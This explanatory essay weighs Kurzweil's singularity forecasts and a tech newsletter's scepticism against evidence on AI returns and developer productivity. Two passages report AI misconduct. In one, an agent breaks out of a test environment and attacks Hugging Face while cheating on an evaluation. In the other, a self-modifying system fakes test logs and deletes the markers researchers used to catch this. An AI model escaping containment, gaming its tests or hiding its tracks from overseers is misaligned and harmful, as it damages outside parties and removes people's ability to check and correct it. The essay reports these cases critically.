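Whether Kurzweil is right may depend on which version of his forecast people remember. A machine could pass his Turing test by text alone, but *Machines of Loving Grace* records that he has also said an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, which seems to include physical tasks such as fixing a sink. The same chapter reports that in 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86 percent, while some independent estimates were much lower. Such scores depend heavily on how the scorer treats vague predictions, and they give a correct prediction about faster chips the same weight as one about the end of ageing.

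His predictions about manufacturing and the body have been much less accurate. In 2005 he wrote that, in the 2020s, nanotechnology-based manufacturing devices would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. With three years of the decade left, no such device is close to being built. He also predicted that within five to ten years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight, and he mocked the biologist James Watson for saying it would take fifty. US regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, later than Kurzweil predicted but much earlier than Watson did. The drug works by reducing appetite.

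Kurzweil also predicts that people will begin to reach "longevity escape velocity" this decade, when medicine adds more than a year of life for every year that passes. Life expectancy in the leading countries rose by about three months a year for much of the twentieth century, so the pace would have to at least quadruple. There is no sign of such an acceleration in 2026. Kurzweil doesn't expect the merger until 2045, so that forecast can't yet count as a failure, but it depends on the nanotechnology that is already late.

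The law of accelerating returns is a claim about information technologies, which may explain the difference. Kurzweil's forecasts have been most accurate where more computing directly improves the product, as with neural networks, and least accurate where somebody also has to build a new kind of machine or test it in a living person. The success of the 2029 forecast is therefore only weak support for the 2045 one.

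### Claims that the singularity is already here

In June 2025 Altman published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity". 21st Century Tech's *Will 2031 Be the Year AI Solves Everything or Not?* quotes it: "We are past the event horizon. The takeoff has started." He went further on a podcast in July 2026, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Fortune (2026) reports that Musk made the same claim on X.

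In the black-hole comparison, passing the event horizon is different from reaching the singularity. The horizon is the boundary beyond which nothing can turn back, while the singularity is at the centre. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares the AI singularity to falling into a black hole, in which a person glides over the horizon. The article adds that it may be impossible to know exactly when the crossing happens. If so, Altman can't know either, and his 2025 statement is closer to a prediction that progress won't stop than to a report of something he observed.

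Neither Musk nor Altman can mean Kurzweil's singularity, because humans have not merged with machines. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Musk's evidence includes AI systems that hacked external computers and solved open mathematics problems. Days before Altman's remark, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. The agent was trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. Critics quoted in The Week call this a failure of OpenAI's security rather than a sign of superintelligence.

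The mathematics is better evidence of ability, but neither example shows AI improving itself faster than people can follow. To show that, AI systems would have to produce better successors, with each generation taking less time and less human help.

The Hugging Face attack may point to a problem that would slow such a process down. An AI that cheats on the tests guiding its own improvement will get better at cheating and not necessarily at anything else. Fortune (2025) discussed Altman's essay alongside the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental AI that rewrites its own code and keeps changes that raise its test scores. Its researchers caught it faking test logs. When they tried to stop this, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the fakes, even though they had told it not to. The researchers noticed because they could read every change to the code, which is much harder when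 the changes come faster than people can check them.

Hassabis has used a more modest word, "foothills", which Marcus calls safer. It allows for rapid progress without implying that the singularity has arrived. Marcus doubts that there will ever be one moment that later generations call the singularity, and says that if there is, it won't come this decade. Kurzweil's date, 2045, also falls after this decade.

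## How D'Monte weighs hype against capability

The December 2025 issue of *Tech Talk* compares the excitement about AI with what AI has achieved. It has no byline, and D'Monte is less likely to have written it than his Substack profile suggests, because Radio and Podcast's *Three decades of tech journalism* (2025) had reported four months earlier that he was stepping down from Mint and its podcast.

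The unnamed writer says that AI agents are bringing AGI closer and that companies are spending heavily on AI. The research firm Gartner expected this spending to approach $1.5 trillion worldwide in 2025. The writer asks whether AI is "delivering returns", finds the evidence contradictory, and considers whether the spending is a bubble. The writer also warns that agents make basic errors and concludes that fully autonomous developers "cannot yet be trusted".

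This argument conflates what AI can do with whether it makes workers faster and whether companies profit from it. Suppose a chatbot takes one minute to draft a contract that would take a lawyer an hour. If the lawyer then spends 50 minutes checking the draft, she saves only nine minutes. If her firm passes that saving on to the client, it earns nothing extra, even though the chatbot can draft contracts.

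### Whether companies profit

The newsletter's most pessimistic figure comes from Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers found that 95 percent of organisations had no measurable return on generative AI, despite spending $30–40 billion. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes the researchers on pilots rather than organisations: "Just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value." A company that makes millions from one of its ten pilots has a 10 percent success rate when pilots are counted, but is a success when organisations are counted.

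The same researchers found that workers at more than 90 percent of companies were using personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40 percent of companies had official subscriptions (Fortune, 2025). The returns on a company's formal AI projects don't include what those workers gain. D'Monte notes that these gains go to individuals and don't appear on company balance sheets.

The most encouraging figure is that 75 percent of large US firms already report a return. It comes from *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst, 2025), a study by the Wharton School and the marketing consultancy GBK Collective. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the study surveyed more than 800 senior leaders at companies with over 1,000 employees and at least $50 million in revenue. Business Wire describes the result as three in four leaders, rather than firms, reporting positive returns. Nearly three-quarters also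 said their companies tracked returns formally, but the 75 percent figure is self-reported, not audited.

Both studies could be right. Suppose a company spends $5 million on AI and saves staff time worth $6 million, but doesn't cut jobs or sell more. An executive could reasonably report a 20 percent return, while the accounts would show a $5 million cost and no new income.

D'Monte also cites Gartner's forecast that companies would abandon 30 percent of generative AI projects after the proof of concept by the end of 2025, but doesn't say whether it came true, although the newsletter appeared in the last days of that period. Dropping some projects at that stage is also normal, because a proof of concept is meant to test cheaply whether an idea is worth pursuing. Gartner's reasons were poor data, rising costs, weak risk controls and unclear business value, and a better model wouldn't help much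 if, for example, a company's sales records were missing.

Poor returns are still some evidence, though weak, against the boldest claims about AI. Companies would probably find it easier to profit from a system that could do a whole job without help, so years of disappointing results would be a reason to doubt that such a system existed. They would be a much weaker reason to doubt that AI can do particular tasks.

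The newsletter's discussion of a bubble illustrates the difference. JP Morgan researchers recall that at the peak of the dot-com boom, customers used only about 7 percent of the world's fibre-optic network. The cables worked, but companies had laid too many. The researchers are less worried about AI because data centres are running at close to 80 percent of capacity. That is reassuring about current demand, but suppliers may be funding some of it. Nvidia, for example, planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys its chips.

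### Whether AI makes programmers faster

D'Monte cites a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to argue that AI can slow teams down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether to allow AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

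The same programmers worked both with and without AI tools in the trial, though the newsletter's comparison of "developers using AI tools" with "those working without them" sounds like it describes two groups of people. This design makes the trial more convincing, because differences in skill between programmers can't explain the result. But the trial measured individuals rather than teams, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent.

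The programmers didn't notice that they were slower. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20 percent. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they would have taken about 119 minutes and believed they had taken about 80. This is also a reason to be cautious about the Wharton survey, since executives are further from the work than these programmers were.

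Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the result. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might well be faster with AI.

Larger trials had already suggested the opposite. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to an assistant that suggested code completed 26 percent more tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 percent. The study came out ten months before the newsletter, which doesn't mention it. People can raise a count of completed tasks by splitting their work into smaller pieces, whereas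 METR's programmers had to define each task before they knew whether they could use AI.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18 percent among the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and by 4 percent among the 47 new ones. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because more programmers were refusing to take part, as they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up programmers by late 2025, so the 19 percent figure was probably out of date when the newsletter repeated it, although METR didn't publish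 this evidence until two months later.

The best evidence from inside a single company comes from a more recent study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

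The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But AI may not have caused the whole increase in output. The main estimate from He et al. is that AI raised each developer's output by 46 percent, after allowing for changes that affected the whole company. Two stricter methods gave 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was clearly different from zero. The gain was about 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones, which fits METR's finding that AI helped least with large, mature projects.

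Writing more code doesn't necessarily mean releasing more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier, before the tools were so common. The gains shrink at each stage between writing code and releasing a product:

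| Measure of output | Level after adopting autocomplete and both kinds of agent |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak-link" model, in which people still have to review the code and manage its release, and extra code can't easily replace their effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort is 0.25. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is ((*c*⁻³ + *h*⁻³)/2)^(−1/3), where *c* is the amount of code and *h* is human effort, both starting at 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Even unlimited code would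 raise it by only 26 percent.

The number of new apps grew in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the researchers can't tell which from the data. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

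### Whether autonomous developers can be trusted

METR's first trial tested people who used AI, so its 19 percent figure is weak evidence about whether an AI agent can work alone. The paper has better evidence for the newsletter's conclusion. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, autonomous agents could often write the core of a solution, but they typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules, so a maintainer would have had to finish the job.

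Agents have improved a great deal since then. METR measures this by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks and giving the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its success rate falls to 50 percent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grew about eightfold in the 11 months after the newsletter.

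A success rate of 50 percent is far too low for work that nobody checks. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model with a 27-hour horizon is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task. It would then succeed 90 percent of the time on tasks of about four hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. The real figures may differ, but an employer who needs near-perfect reliability can hand over only tasks much shorter than 27 hours.

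If a program can test whether code works, a company can run an agent four times and keep any version that passes. If each attempt independently has a 50 percent chance of success, at least one will work about 94 percent of the time. This approach fails when nobody can write a reliable test. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

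The company that He and colleagues studied has already handed much of its code review to AI. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers commented on 21 percent, down from 39 percent.

Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes, which is some evidence that the company's trust was reasonable. But this measure misses unnoticed faults and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The newsletter's conclusion was sound in December 2025. A year later it is too broad for coding tasks with good automatic tests, but it still holds for work that depends on judgment.

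The 2026 issues of *Tech Talk* give little sign that the newsletter's view has changed. Reletter lists three from early in the year, on AI's "fiction", the "agentic internet" and the India AI Impact Summit. *What should we do when AI starts believing its own fiction?* (Kumari, 2026) reproduces the opening of the first. The issue's writer warns that invented facts can mislead even experts when the subject is not their own, and that models now learn partly from text that other models wrote. These warnings extend the December worry about errors, but none of the three openings returns to autonomous developers or AGI, and none carries D'Monte's byline.

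### Rapid capabilities, slow organisations

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor offers an explanation for the gap between what AI can do and what companies gain from it. In *Beyond Superintelligence*, a July 2025 podcast for Carnegie India (Singh and Kapoor, 2025), he calls AI a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, whose effects will spread over decades. He doubts forecasts of an AGI catastrophe because he thinks current systems are not on track to reach general intelligence, and because he argues that even capable systems gain power only through the choices of people and institutions.

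Kapoor now relies more on the argument about institutions. In November 2026 he, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR found the same gap.

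The newsletter's writer and these three researchers would probably agree about most of the facts. The writer mentions the MIT researchers' explanation that projects fail because of fragile workflows and weak integration into a company's main operations, but still presents low returns, like agents' errors, as a reason to be sceptical of the boom. Kapoor and his co-authors think a capable technology should produce slow returns at first, and they would expect them even if agents stopped making mistakes. The computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s are a precedent because, as He and colleagues note, they raised productivity only where companies also reorganised their work.

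The writer advises companies to choose a problem before a technology, which should help them avoid wasting money, whereas Kapoor and his co-authors want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Reform and resilience would matter even if every company spent its AI budget wisely.

The hardest question for their position is how slow organisations are. The company He and colleagues describe doubled its pull requests in ten months, partly by having AI do reviews that would otherwise have delayed it. The case was unusually favourable, with no limit on developers' spending on AI tools, and the monthly bill for one tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer. But if AI can remove one human bottleneck, it may remove others.

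AI laboratories may adapt fastest. Newsroom America describes another METR study from November 2026, which suggests that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, capabilities could accelerate while most other organisations were still learning to use the previous generation of models, and companies' returns would become an even poorer guide to what AI can do.
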